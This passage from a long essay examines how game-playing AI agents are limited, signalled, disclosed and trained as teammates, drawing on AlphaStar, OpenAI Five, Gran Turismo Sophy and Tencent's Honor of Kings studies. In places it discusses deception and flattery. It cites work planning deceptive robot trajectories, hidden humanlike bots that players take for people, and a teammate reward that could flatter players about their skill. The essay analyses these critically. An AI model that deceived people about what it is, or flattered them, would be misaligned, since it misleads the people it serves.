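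The camera did not make the agent's view quite human either. AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map, and it could aim at locations more accurately than a person outside the camera's view, though less accurately within it. It also received some information that people have to infer or remember, such as the upgrades of a visible enemy unit. The researchers say that the agent did not seem to exploit its advantages in selecting and aiming, because its training kept it close to human play.

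In experiments with smaller agents, using the camera and lowering the action limit each reduced performance. Raising the action limit also made the agent weaker, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that it may have spent more effort perfecting small manoeuvres and less on learning varied strategies. If so, the action limit, which was meant to protect human opponents, also made AlphaStar a better player.

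Wünsch said that the new limits made AlphaStar feel very different from the version shown in January. He said its control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. He is well qualified to judge, but he was also a team member and co-author.

The revised agent was rated above 99.8 per cent of the game's ranked players. Its best rating, 6,275, was slightly below the 6,334 that the researchers estimated for Wünsch, although the earlier version had beaten him 5–0. This doesn't prove that the limits made AlphaStar less dominant. In 2018, Wünsch was not playing his usual race, and the agent needed to know only one race and one map. Online, it had to play all three races on four maps.

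### Grok and League of Legends

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, play the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. *TLoL* (2025), a project page about AI for the game, quotes his two conditions. The model could see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with no more detail than a person with 20/20 vision would see, and its reaction time and click rate could be "no faster than human". VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* adds that the model would have no direct access to the game's code or data.

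TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok* reported that T1, the six-time world champions, had accepted the challenge. Particle.news' *Musk Proposes 2026 Grok 5 Match Against League of Legends Champions* reported that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's developer, replied "let's discuss", but that nobody had formally arranged a match. There seem to be no reports of a match since.

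The camera rule is stricter than anything OpenAI Five or AlphaStar had to follow, but the speed rule is much vaguer. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took it to mean average human abilities, which would put Grok at a disadvantage against professionals, but Musk's wording could also allow the speed of the fastest person alive. The rule also doesn't specify whether the click limit applies to each second or to the whole game, a difference that mattered a great deal with AlphaStar. The organisers would also have to decide whether to let five copies of Grok share what they saw without speaking.

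### Rubber-banding

All these limits leave the result open. Rubber-banding, by contrast, makes the result closer by changing opponents' speed during a race to keep them near the player, which gives the cars unequal performance.

Suppose a player averages 51 metres per second and an opponent averages 50. Without rubber-banding, the player would be 100 metres ahead after a lap of 100 seconds and a kilometre ahead after ten laps. Now suppose the game gives the opponent an extra 0.05 metres per second for every metre it is behind. If the gap is g metres, it grows at a rate of

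1 − 0.05g

metres per second, so it stops growing at 20 metres. A player who averages 52 metres per second would settle 40 metres ahead. Driving faster still helps, but only by a fixed distance, however long the race lasts.

This makes most of the race count for very little. A good first lap gives a player almost no lasting advantage, while a mistake at the last corner can lose the race because there is no time to recover. A player who understands the system might sensibly drive gently until the final lap. A golf handicap also evens out the players' chances, but they know it beforehand and it doesn't grow when one of them plays a good hole. The same is true of a difficulty setting that stays fixed during a race.

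Turn 10 said in 2023 that it had removed rubber-banding from its new Forza Motorsport. The claim is plausible because the studio had trained a much faster computer driver. Developers often need rubber-banding to hide how slow their computer opponents are, but a driver that is fast enough without help can run at a lower fixed level against weaker players.

Some Gran Turismo 7 players have complained of rubber-banding in the game's custom races, where players choose the settings. These reports are hard to confirm while racing, because a car that keeps catching up may be using the slipstream, and one that falls back may have lost time fighting another car. A player could test this by running the same race several times, sometimes far ahead of the field and sometimes far behind it, and comparing the opponents' lap times. If an opponent with a clear track is consistently faster when the player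 is ahead, the game is probably adjusting its speed.

### Choosing what to equalise

A delay limits how quickly an agent can respond to a surprise, but it doesn't stop the agent from preparing for what it can predict. It is therefore a weak limit on an empty track, though potentially a strong one in traffic. An action limit restricts how many commands the agent gives without making any of them less accurate. It should apply to short periods as well as long ones, and the developer should compare the agent's useful actions with people's. Limiting the agent to a camera view can keep it from using information that a person wouldn't have, but the agent may still take in the whole picture at once.

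Even with all of these limits, a stronger player should usually win. That is the right outcome if the match is meant to test whether the agent plays better than a champion. A developer who wants an even game for an ordinary customer can choose a weaker agent instead of secretly changing the opponent's speed. DeepMind already had a version of AlphaStar that had only imitated human games, and it averaged a rating of 3,699. The player who had three chances in a million of beating the finished agent would have had about an even chance against this version.

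## Can players tell what an agent is and what it is about to do?

A driver alongside an agent needs to know early whether it will turn in or leave room. Slowing the agent's reactions doesn't make this easier to predict, and Gran Turismo Sophy was not rewarded for making it clear. Robotics researchers have studied the problem more closely, because someone clearing a table with a robot has to guess which object its arm is reaching for.

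### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion from predictable motion, which people often treat as the same. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this to a diary in its owner's usual scrawl, which is predictable but not legible.

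Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and a path with cost C has a probability proportional to e^(−C). By Bayes' rule, after seeing the first part of a path, ξ, the observer gives each possible goal G the probability

P(G | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | G) × P(G)

where P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. If the observer considers only the cheapest way to reach each goal, this becomes

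P(G | ξ) ∝ e^(V_G(start) − V_G(now)) × P(G)

V_G is the lowest cost of reaching the goal G from a given position. A goal becomes more probable as the remaining cost of reaching it falls.

Suppose an agent follows a rival down a straight and will pass on the left. The rival thinks left and right equally likely, and either pass would cost 3 from the agent's starting position. If the agent moves left early, the remaining cost might fall to 2 for a pass on the left and rise to 4 for one on the right. The left pass then has a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the right pass a weight of e⁻¹ = 0.37, so the rival should be 88 per cent sure of a pass on the left. If the agent stays directly behind, the rival should still think both sides equally likely.

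A legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement and gives early moments more weight, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out. Here are invented figures for the two ways of passing:

| Moment | Weight | Probability of "left" if the agent moves early | Probability of "left" if it moves late |
|---|---|---|---|
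| 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Legibility score | | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The early move gives up some of the slipstream, so suppose its total cost is 3.5, compared with 3 for the late move. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as e^(−C), which gives 0.030 for the early move and 0.050 for the late one. The early move is easier to read, but an expert who knew the plan would expect it less.

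More exaggeration does not always help. In experiments with novice users, Dragan and Srinivasa found that some unpredictability was often necessary to convey a goal, but too much confused people and made them less confident. The formula cannot account for this confusion because it covers only the goals on the observer's list. A rival who sees a car swerve to the far edge of the track may well conclude that it has lost control.

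Robots that share a task with someone have good reason to make their movements legible, but racing drivers have a reason to hide where they will pass. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the mathematics of legible movement to plan deceptive movement, in which a robot heads towards a decoy goal before curving towards the real one. Racing drivers call this selling a dummy, and few people would call it unsporting if the driver leaves room afterwards. So a developer shouldn't reward legibility everywhere. A rival isn't entitled to know which side the agent will choose, but once the cars are side by side, the rival does need to know that the agent will hold its line.

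### The faces above Sophy's cars

When Sophy came to Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023 for the Race Together event, emoticons appeared above its cars during the race. Polyphony Digital's *Announcing 'Race Together', a New Time-Limited Event Featuring Gran Turismo Sophy!* told players that the emoticons showed how the agent was "reacting to what is happening on track" and let it convey many emotions.

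The game, not the agent, produces the emoticons, choosing them according to specific racing situations. Sony AI's Kaushik Subramanian and Patrick MacAlpine told GTPlanet at a later exhibition in Amsterdam that the emoticons were Polyphony Digital's work. Subramanian said their main purpose was to let players engage with the agent in interesting ways and "maybe interpret what the AI is doing".

Such a signal can tell a player about the situation that triggered it. If a face appears whenever another car is close behind Sophy, a player who can't see that car learns that it is there. This may even help the player guess Sophy's next move, because the policy responds to the same situation. But once the player knows the full situation s, the face e adds nothing about the next action a:

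P(a | s, e) = P(a | s)

If the game showed an angry face for ten seconds after a collision, a player would probably expect revenge and leave extra room. Unless Sophy drives differently after a collision, the face would slow the player down for no reason. A cheerful face above a car that is about to turn in would be worse. Polyphony Digital has not published what triggers the real emoticons, so we can't tell how often they mislead players.

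A developer could test the emoticons by recording what the agent does in the seconds after each face appears. If aggressive moves were no more common after the angry face than after the others, the developer could change its trigger or treat it as decoration. The Amsterdam version offered a better basis for a signal because players could adjust the agent's aggression during the race, and a face tied to that setting would show something that affects the agent's driving. Subramanian said that the emoticons helped show other players which aggressive mode the agent was in.

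### "Above 95 per cent"

In June 2018, OpenAI Five's developers added an output to the Dota 2 agent's network that estimated its chance of winning, so that they could examine its predictions. During matches, the system posted this estimate in the chat that both teams could read.

The network learned to make these estimates from 30-second segments of games. According to Berner and colleagues, the correct answer for a segment that included the end of a game was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For any other segment, the software used the network's own estimate at the end of the segment as the answer for the whole segment. Over many games, the results came to influence the network's estimates even for the opening minutes.

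OpenAI (2018) reports three estimates of OpenAI Five's chance of winning, from a match that August against former professionals and commentators. After the teams had picked their heroes for the first game, the estimate was 95 per cent, although the line-ups looked about even to human observers. It was 76.2 per cent for the second game, and OpenAI Five won both. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the agent, which lost after an estimate of 2.9 per cent. So people could learn from the messages how much the choice of heroes favoured one side, which they had not seen for themselves.

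The best-known message came in the first game against the world champions, OG, in April 2019. According to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), OG's players were doing well after about 18 minutes and asked for a new estimate. Less than a minute later, after winning a fight, OpenAI Five announced that its chance of winning the game was above 95 per cent. This confused everyone, because the game had looked very even. Within two minutes, the agent had broken through the middle of OG's defences. Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG said afterwards, "I thought we had game one for sure" (The Register, 2019).

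His teammate Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka took the message as information but thought the number was wrong. In LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, he suggested that the agent was judging its chances against a copy of itself, and that a human team had a much better chance. He was right that the number came from self-play, which OpenAI had used to train the estimate. Berner and colleagues found that agents from a separate training run gave similar estimates when they replayed the game, but those agents had also trained on self-play and would share any bias it caused. OG's defeat doesn't show whether the estimate was accurate either, since a team with a 20 per cent chance would usually lose too.

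Against the general public, OpenAI Five's estimates of its chance of winning were probably too low rather than too high. Copies of an agent playing each other win half the time on average, but OpenAI Five won nearly all of its public games. An estimate that was accurate in self-play would therefore have been far too low at the start of most public games.

The messages seem rude only when nobody asked for them. The Game Haus discusses them under the heading "Trash Talk" and says the system posted some unprompted when the estimate passed a threshold. Kotaku Australia's *Dota 2 Pros Play Bots, Get Wrecked* described the bots in the 2018 match as "talking plenty of smack". A person who kept telling opponents they were about to lose would be a bad sport, even if the figures were correct. But OG's players requested an update, so nobody could call the answer a taunt. A developer could keep the useful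 part by showing the estimate only to spectators or to players who ask.

A number like this can also affect how people play. Vainikka said that he and his teammates overthought the agent's moves. When it attacked, they would think "it must know something that I don't", and then realise that it wasn't always so clever. He was describing the agent's play in general, but telling players that the agent is almost certain to win is unlikely to help.

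At the same event, the agent paused before choosing each hero. Brooke Chan, an OpenAI developer, told the host that the agent chose instantly and that the pause was artificial, added to avoid rushing the human players. That was considerate, but a player who didn't know this might have thought a long pause meant a difficult decision.

### Reading the agent's plans

Players can't tell from an agent's chance of winning what it will do next. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small separate networks to predict this from the agent's internal memory. One predicted which enemy buildings each hero would soon help to attack. When the researchers drew these predictions on the map, a viewer could see an attack coming. In one game against OG, the map showed the agent's team heading for the towers in the middle 55 seconds before the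 attack was about to succeed. In the other game, the system stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy hero arrived to defend it.

Unlike the emoticons, these predictions depend on the memory that also guides the agent's actions. They can still mislead someone who reads them as probabilities. The software trained them towards 1 for an event on the next step and towards

(1 − 1/900)^T

for an event T steps away. At about 7.5 steps a second, an attack that is certain to happen in one minute should produce a value of 0.61. An attack that has a 61 per cent chance of happening immediately should produce the same value. A player would need to know which of these it was, and the display would have to separate likelihood from timing.

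Showing these predictions to opponents would also ruin the game, because a team that always knows the target can always defend it. The predictions are better suited to commentators and human teammates. In cooperative games, human teammates could see some of OpenAI Five's plans.

### What makes an agent look human?

Resembling a person is different from being legible or predictable. A car that flashed an arrow before every pass would be very easy to read but unlike a human driver, and many human drivers are hard to read.

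Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, studied what people look for when they judge whether a game character moves like a human. Their agents had to run from a small island to one of 16 places on the main map of Bleeding Edge, the combat game in which Jelley and colleagues later tried preference training. Two existing agents had learned to do this as quickly as possible, but they swung the camera wildly, bumped into walls and sometimes moved oddly slowly. The researchers trained a third agent with a penalty for each of these faults. They also gave it 14 actions instead of eight so that it could turn more smoothly. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal, so people could not identify any of them by differences in skill.

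The judges were American crowd workers. Each watched six pairs of videos, with a person in one video and an agent in the other, and chose which of the two moved more like a human would in the real world. They also explained each choice and rated their certainty.

| Agent | Judges | Median share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First existing agent, no camera image | 50 | 83% |
| Second existing agent, with camera image | 50 | 83% |
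| New agent with extra penalties | 92 | 50% |

The new agent passed the researchers' test, which required that the judges' median accuracy not differ significantly from chance. The test is fairly blunt because each judge saw only six pairs. A median of 50 per cent means three correct answers, and the median would probably still be three if judges were right 55 per cent of the time. But the difference from the older agents is large, and producing it took only three simple penalties and some finer controls.

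Judges mentioned smooth movement most, along with a clear sense of purpose and sensible reactions to the surroundings. A sense of purpose overlaps with legibility, since a runner seems purposeful when an observer can tell where it is going. Judges disagreed about what some cues meant. The more accurate judges tended to see smooth movement as human, while the less accurate ones more often saw it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Experience with games did not make judges more accurate. Judges were most confident about the second existing agent.

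Judges also understood the question in different ways. One said that nobody in real life could jump down so far without getting hurt. Another thought that a brief bump into a wall looked human, because players get distracted. The researchers had penalized their agent for bumping into walls during training. A penalty like this can make a character look more like a real runner, but it may also make it look less like one controlled by a player.

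*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) lists 13 difficulties in making agents human-like, several of which concern conduct more than movement. People waste time for fun, lose their tempers, learn from their mistakes and follow social norms. In the tactical game Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, a bot with two soldiers left won by shooting through one of them to hit the last enemy. The move was legal, but people rarely do this to their own side.

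They also trained a neural network to tell people from bots in that game. Its input was up to 250 successive states of a match, including the positions of soldiers and the damage each side had done. The network recognised 81 per cent of the human players, and 87 per cent of the players it labelled human were human. The bots used hand-designed scoring and search rather than learning, so the result may not carry over to learned agents. But the result suggests that software with a full record of a match can find differences that someone watching a 12-second video would miss.

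### Telling people that they are playing a machine

Milani and colleagues wanted characters that move convincingly, but wrote that they did not wish to deceive players into thinking that a person controlled the characters. Even if an agent behaves well, signals clearly and looks natural, its developer can still wrong players by hiding what it is. Disclosure is therefore a separate norm, and it applies to the developer rather than to how the agent drives or fights.

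When DeepMind tested AlphaStar in 2019, Blizzard let StarCraft II players on its European servers opt in to possibly facing the agent, and they could change their minds at any time. AlphaStar played anonymously, so those who had opted in didn't know which of their games were against it, and the results counted towards their ratings as usual. Blizzard wanted all the games to take place under the same conditions. This was a good reason for anonymity, because people who know they face a machine may look for tricks that they would never try on a person, or overthink as OG's players did. Opting in meant that nobody who objected had to take part, although the players who agreed may not have been typical.

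In its public games that year, OpenAI told players they were facing an agent, and described OpenAI Five as one that people could "knowingly interact with". As a result, it could not see how people would have played against an unidentified opponent.

Commercial studios have sometimes asked for less consent than DeepMind did. Epic Games announced in 2019 that it would add bots to Fortnite that behaved much like ordinary players, and that people would meet fewer of them as they improved. The announcement didn't identify which opponents were bots. Within weeks of NetEase releasing the team shooter Marvel Rivals in December 2024, players complained that its casual mode was matching them against unlabeled teams of what looked like bots, often after several defeats. They inferred this from clues such as odd names and clumsy play, which can't show whether NetEase had trained the bots or scripted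 them. The case is therefore evidence about disclosure but not about learned agents.

Studios have understandable reasons for using humanlike bots. Świechowski and Ślęzak mention the "cold start" of an online game, when too few people are playing to fill its matches. Bots can also give beginners an easier opponent, or give a win to someone on a losing streak. That win depends on concealment, because it is less consoling if the player knows the opponent was a bot. But a studio could label the bots that fill empty places and still start the match on time, though some players would probably leave.

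The objection to hidden bots is that players care who they have beaten. Someone who spends an evening improving a rating believes that it compares them with other people. Hidden bots also make players suspect that human opponents are bots. A player who mistakes a clumsy beginner for a bot may ram or taunt them, thinking that no one is there to mind.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Providers must give the information clearly, no later than the start of the first interaction. The article has no general exemption for games.

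For Sophy or a Drivatar in a single-player race, the exception for obvious cases should apply. That exception is much harder to invoke for a bot that has a human-sounding name and a place in an online match. A bot that blocks someone's car or shoots at their character seems to "interact directly" with them, though a studio might argue that a silent opponent does not. It is less clear whether a general notice like Epic's would be enough. The article requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and a player who knows only that some opponents are bots may not know whether the one in front of them is. AlphaStar's blind matches would raise the same question today, even though the players had agreed to them.

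Whether the duty applies also depends on how a studio built its bots. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition give a traditional chess program as an example of an excluded system. The Act would normally cover a learned opponent but might not cover a simple scripted one. A studio could therefore avoid the duty by replacing a trained bot with a script, and a player who mistook the script for a person would be no better informed.

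## How are learned teammates trained to serve the person beside them?

Some bots that fill empty places in online matches join the player's team. They can play very well and still spoil the match for the person they are supposed to help.

Honor of Kings, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2, has monsters that strengthen whoever kills them. An agent trained only to win will take a monster that a human teammate is already fighting if it can kill the monster faster and doing so helps the team slightly more. It also ignores the teammate's signals and often finishes a fight before they get there. The team may win, but the human has had little to do. One person who tested such an agent for Tencent, the game's owner, said that it "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

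### Rewarding what the agent adds

That comment comes from Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, who retrained the agent to be more considerate. The original agent, Wukong, had learned to win in all-agent teams. The researchers asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match, and a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score got more votes than victory. The players also wanted to take part in team fights, collect resources and have highlights, such as killing several enemies in quick succession. The researchers wrote a reward function for these four personal goals, which gives, for example, 1 point for a kill and 2 for a highlight.

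The simplest method is to add the player's points to the agent's own reward. An agent trained this way followed its partner around for the whole match, and its team won far less often. Gao and colleagues attribute this to poor credit assignment, because a player earns many points without help and the agent can get credit for them just by being there.

They therefore rewarded a second agent for human gain, which they define as

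Δ(s, a) = E[G_H | s, a] − V_H(s)

G_H is the discounted total of the player's future points. The first term is its expected value if the agent takes action a in situation s. V_H(s) is its expected value in the same situation with the original Wukong as a teammate. The baseline is therefore a player with a selfish teammate, not a player alone, so an agent can produce a gain just by no longer taking the player's monsters.

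Training had two stages:

1. The researchers froze Wukong and teamed it with a network that imitated human play. A second network learned to estimate V_H from these matches, which took 12 hours.
2. They froze that estimate and retrained Wukong for 40 hours. Another network learned the average positive gain in each situation, and the agent got extra credit for actions that beat this average. Half of the training used teams without the imitation player, so that the agent would not forget how to win.

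### Two ways to rank the same actions

Here are invented numbers for the monster. In this situation, the player can expect 5 points towards personal goals with the original agent.

| Agent's action | Team's expected reward | Player's expected points | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the monster | 12 | 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Guard the player, who takes it | 11 | 8 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

A reward for team success favours taking the monster, while a reward for human gain favours guarding the player. Gao and colleagues combined the two and gave human gain a weight of 2. Taking the monster then scores 12 − (2 × 1) = 10, and guarding the player scores 11 + (2 × 3) = 17. Any weight above 0.25 would lead to the same choice here. Somebody has to choose the weight, as with Sophy's collision penalty.

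Subtracting 5 points from both rows does not change this ranking. In theory, subtracting a number that depends only on the situation never changes which policy is best. The agent that followed its partner around also trained with such a subtraction, using the player's expected points with the current version of the agent. So the better results must come from how the second agent learned from noisy samples, or from details such as the special treatment of positive gains. The researchers' explanation may still be right, but they did not isolate the cause.

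### Fewer wins and happier players

The 30 players, half from the top 1 per cent of players and half from the top 30 per cent, each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing which type of agent they had. The opposing team was always four copies of Wukong and the imitation player. The researchers left out the agent that followed its partner around because it rarely won.

| | Top 1%: Wukong | Top 1%: gain-trained | Top 30%: Wukong | Top 30%: gain-trained |
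|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Player's MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Player's highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

A rating of 3 meant the experience was close to playing with human teammates, so the strong players found Wukong about as good as people and the others found it worse. Both groups clearly preferred the gain-trained agent, even though the players earned an extra $2 for each win.

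The considerate agent's effect on wins is less certain. If the players divided their matches equally between the two agents, each column covers 150 matches, and the strong players won eight fewer with the considerate agent and the other players six fewer. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the win rate also fell slightly in simulations of 10,000 matches per agent, so a small drop in wins is likely.

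The ratings may exaggerate the benefit. Before the test, the researchers told all players that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. Wukong had never learned to give that help, so it may have seemed worse to them than it would have to players who expected none.

A developer can change the balance between winning and helping. Raising the weight on the player's goals increased the player's points in simulation, but with a very large weight the team lost so many matches that even the MVP score fell. In another version, the agent helped only when its estimate of the team's prospects was above a threshold. This recovered some wins, but it denies help with personal goals to players on losing teams, who may want it most.

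### Asking a teammate for help

A fixed list of goals can't tell an agent that the player wants help with the dragon now. Players of Honor of Kings ask for this by dragging a button onto a small map, which shows their teammates a signal. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, taught agents to answer these signals and send their own. (MOBA stands for multiplayer online battle arena.)

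The software turns each signal into a "meta-command" that states where to go, what to do there and how long to spend on it. The place is one of 144 squares on the map. The time is always 20 seconds, because strong human players complete about 80 per cent of such plans within that time. Training had three phases:

1. A network studied recordings of top players and learned to predict where a player would be 20 seconds later, and what they would be doing. Agents used these predictions as their own meta-commands.
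2. The researchers retrained Wukong to carry out meta-commands, with a bonus for getting closer to the stated place. It completed 82 per cent of them and played about as well as before. With a much larger bonus it completed almost all of them but lost more matches, partly because following a bad command could get it killed.
3. A third network, the selector, learned through self-play to estimate how valuable each available command was. The agent then followed the most valuable one, which might be its own.

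When an agent accepts a player's command, it goes to the right place, but the software replaces the requested action with the one the agent rates highest there. If a player asks it to kill the dragon, it may go to the dragon but fight an enemy hero. The substitution is usually sensible, though the player might well think the agent misunderstood.

The researchers compared this agent with one that ignored commands and one that chose among them at random. The table shows results for teams of one person and four agents in another 30-player test with the same mix of skill levels. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the top 1 per cent and the second for the top 30 per cent.

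| Agent | Matches won | Rating for responding to commands | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores commands | 42% / 23% | 2.2 / 2.3 | 2.5 / 2.7 |
| Chooses a command at random | 28% / 5% | 2.5 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| Chooses the most valuable command | 54% / 37% | 4.1 / 4.0 | 4.5 / 4.3 |

Players thought the random agent responded slightly better than the one that ignored them, but they liked the random agent least by a wide margin. Gao and colleagues conclude that collaboration matters, but less than winning. *The Participation Game* (2023) similarly describes a survey in which online players preferred an AI teammate to an unknown person if the AI could help them win.

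The 2024 study seems to contradict this, because its players preferred the agent that won less often. The size of the drop in win rate probably explains the difference. Random obedience reduced the win rate by 14 to 18 percentage points and gave players little in return, while the considerate agent reduced it by about 5 and gave them more to do. People may accept a few extra defeats for a better match, but not as many as random obedience caused.

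Strong players followed 78.5 per cent of the selective agent's suggestions, slightly more than the 75 per cent they followed from one another. The agent followed 73 per cent of strong players' suggestions but only 61 per cent of weaker players', presumably because weaker players more often made unwise ones.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's reward included a form of generosity between teammates. Berner and colleagues used a number called team spirit, τ, to share rewards among the five heroes on a team. If hero i earns ρᵢ points and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

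rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

The value τ sets how much the heroes share their points, from 0, where each hero keeps its own, to 1, where all five receive the average. OpenAI started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. Sharing everything from the start would have made it harder for each hero to learn which of its own actions had helped. Gao and colleagues later described a similar problem.

The formula determines how a hero should weigh its own life against a teammate's. A death subtracts 1 point from the hero that dies, so it lowers the team's average by 0.2. Leaving aside the other rewards, this is what one death takes from a hero:

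| Team spirit | Own death | Teammate's death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.76 | −0.06 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At 0.3, a hero should let a teammate die to save itself. At 1, the two deaths are equally bad, so dying for a teammate makes sense whenever the survivor is likely to do more for the team.

At the April 2019 event where OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OpenAI also put people and agents on the same teams. The Dota personality Sheever said afterwards, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point", and that the hero had believed in her, which human teammates seldom did. Every teammate the agent had trained with was a copy of itself, so it may have helped her because it treated her hero as though another expert agent controlled it.

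OpenAI reported that its testers felt supported, learned from the agents and generally had fun. This is weaker evidence than Tencent's tests because it comes from an announcement celebrating a success and includes no ratings. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode when it opened to the public.

Complete team spirit makes an agent value a teammate's points as much as its own. This still differs from a reward for human gain, because the points are given for things that help win the match. In the monster example, an agent with τ at 1 should still take the monster, because the team expects 12 points if it does and 11 if it doesn't.

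### When scores and preferences came apart

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can see everyone's cards except their own and can give one another a limited number of hints. A team needs to agree on what a hint means, so a skilful partner can still be very hard to play with.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared a learned agent with a bot that followed hand-written rules. People played with both without being told which was which. The learned agent's training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people much preferred the rule-based bot. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers worked, reported that players found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well. Part of the problem was legibility,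 since a hint is useful only if the partner can work out what it means.

Researchers then tried to make learned partners easier to play with. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes an agent that trained with a model of a human player instead of copies of itself. Lincoln Laboratory trained another agent with partners that had distinct styles of play, and the agent had to recognise each style and adapt to it.

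By 2025, people no longer consistently preferred rule-based partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment in which 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another. Agents based on off-belief learning, a method that discourages agents from developing private codes, received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. The 2021 result therefore applies to one kind of training rather than to learned teammates in general. Its warning about scores has held up better, because the final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures such as how varied the agent's actions were.

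### A companion in PUBG

In June 2026, KRAFTON tested a teammate that players could talk to in its shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds. The company's announcement, carried by 蕃新聞 as *《絕地求生》開啟「PUBG Ally」AI 夥伴測試，迎來 CPC 共同遊玩新時代！* (2026), describes a two-week trial of a mode in which each player had a partner called Ella. Ella runs on a system called PUBG Ally, which includes a small language model on the player's own computer. The system moves and loots as quickly as possible, but considers the state of the match and the conversation so far when deciding strategy.

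KRAFTON says Ally can fetch items the player asks for, help revive teammates and make its own decisions in combat. A good teammate should do all of this, but etiquette also covers things the player hasn't asked for. If Ella finds a good rifle that both teammates could use, an order to fetch items doesn't settle who gets it.

Recordings of people playing with the agent could help train it. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that KRAFTON rented entire internet cafes and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with development versions of its agent, to learn how players cooperated with it. The company installed improved versions as the tests went on. The tests gave KRAFTON evidence about how the agent and real people played together, which OpenAI Five never had in training.

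*크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표* (곽, 2026) quotes Sung Jun-sik, who leads KRAFTON's research on AI for games, as saying that users dislike bots that play too well. His team is developing Ally for a range of uses, from filling an empty place to playing as well as a person, rather than simply making the strongest possible partner.

### Can help become flattery?

Tencent's considerate agent raised the weaker players' MVP scores to 9.10, above the 8.86 that players in the top 1 per cent achieved with Wukong. But the weaker players won only 30 per cent of their matches. If they took the score as a measure of their own skill, the agent's help led them to overestimate it. A human teammate who quietly let a friend finish off every enemy would have the same effect.

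The players' enjoyment was still real, since they knew their teammates would help them and many people like a game that gives them a chance to look good. But a developer who hid the help would encourage players to draw the wrong conclusion from their scores. Training directly on enjoyment ratings could make this worse, because an agent would get the same reward whether a player had played well or had only been flattered.

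Condescension is a separate risk, which the definition of human gain only partly reduces. An agent gets little reward for helping with something the player would have managed anyway. But if a player has a 30 per cent chance of beating a strong enemy alone, and the agent's help raises it to 90 per cent, the gain is large and the reward favours stepping in, even if the player wanted to fight alone. The reward therefore encourages help where the player is weakest, which is often where they have the most to learn. It also counts only points within the match, so an agent gets no credit for letting someone fail today and improve by next week.

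A developer could reduce this problem by counting a gain only when the player had signalled for help, which would combine the ideas of the two Tencent studies. Some players would forget to ask, and beginners may not know what to ask for, so the developer might offer unrequested help as a setting. To check for flattery, the developer could tell players after a match what the agent had done for them and see whether their ratings fell. A later match without help would show whether they had improved.

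An agent that serves only the person beside it could be a bad teammate to everyone else. In the test of human gain, one person played with four agents, so nobody else lost anything when the agents gave up wins for that person's highlights. With two people on the team, giving a monster to one means withholding it from the other.

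## How were the agents adjusted for ordinary players, and how did players respond?

Sony AI built Gran Turismo Sophy to beat champions, then had to adapt it for a game whose slower players may take 40 seconds longer per lap. From 2023 to 2025, Sony AI and Polyphony Digital released four versions in Gran Turismo 7. Their announcements describe the cars and tracks the agent could handle in much more detail than how it treated nearby drivers.

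### A better car for the player

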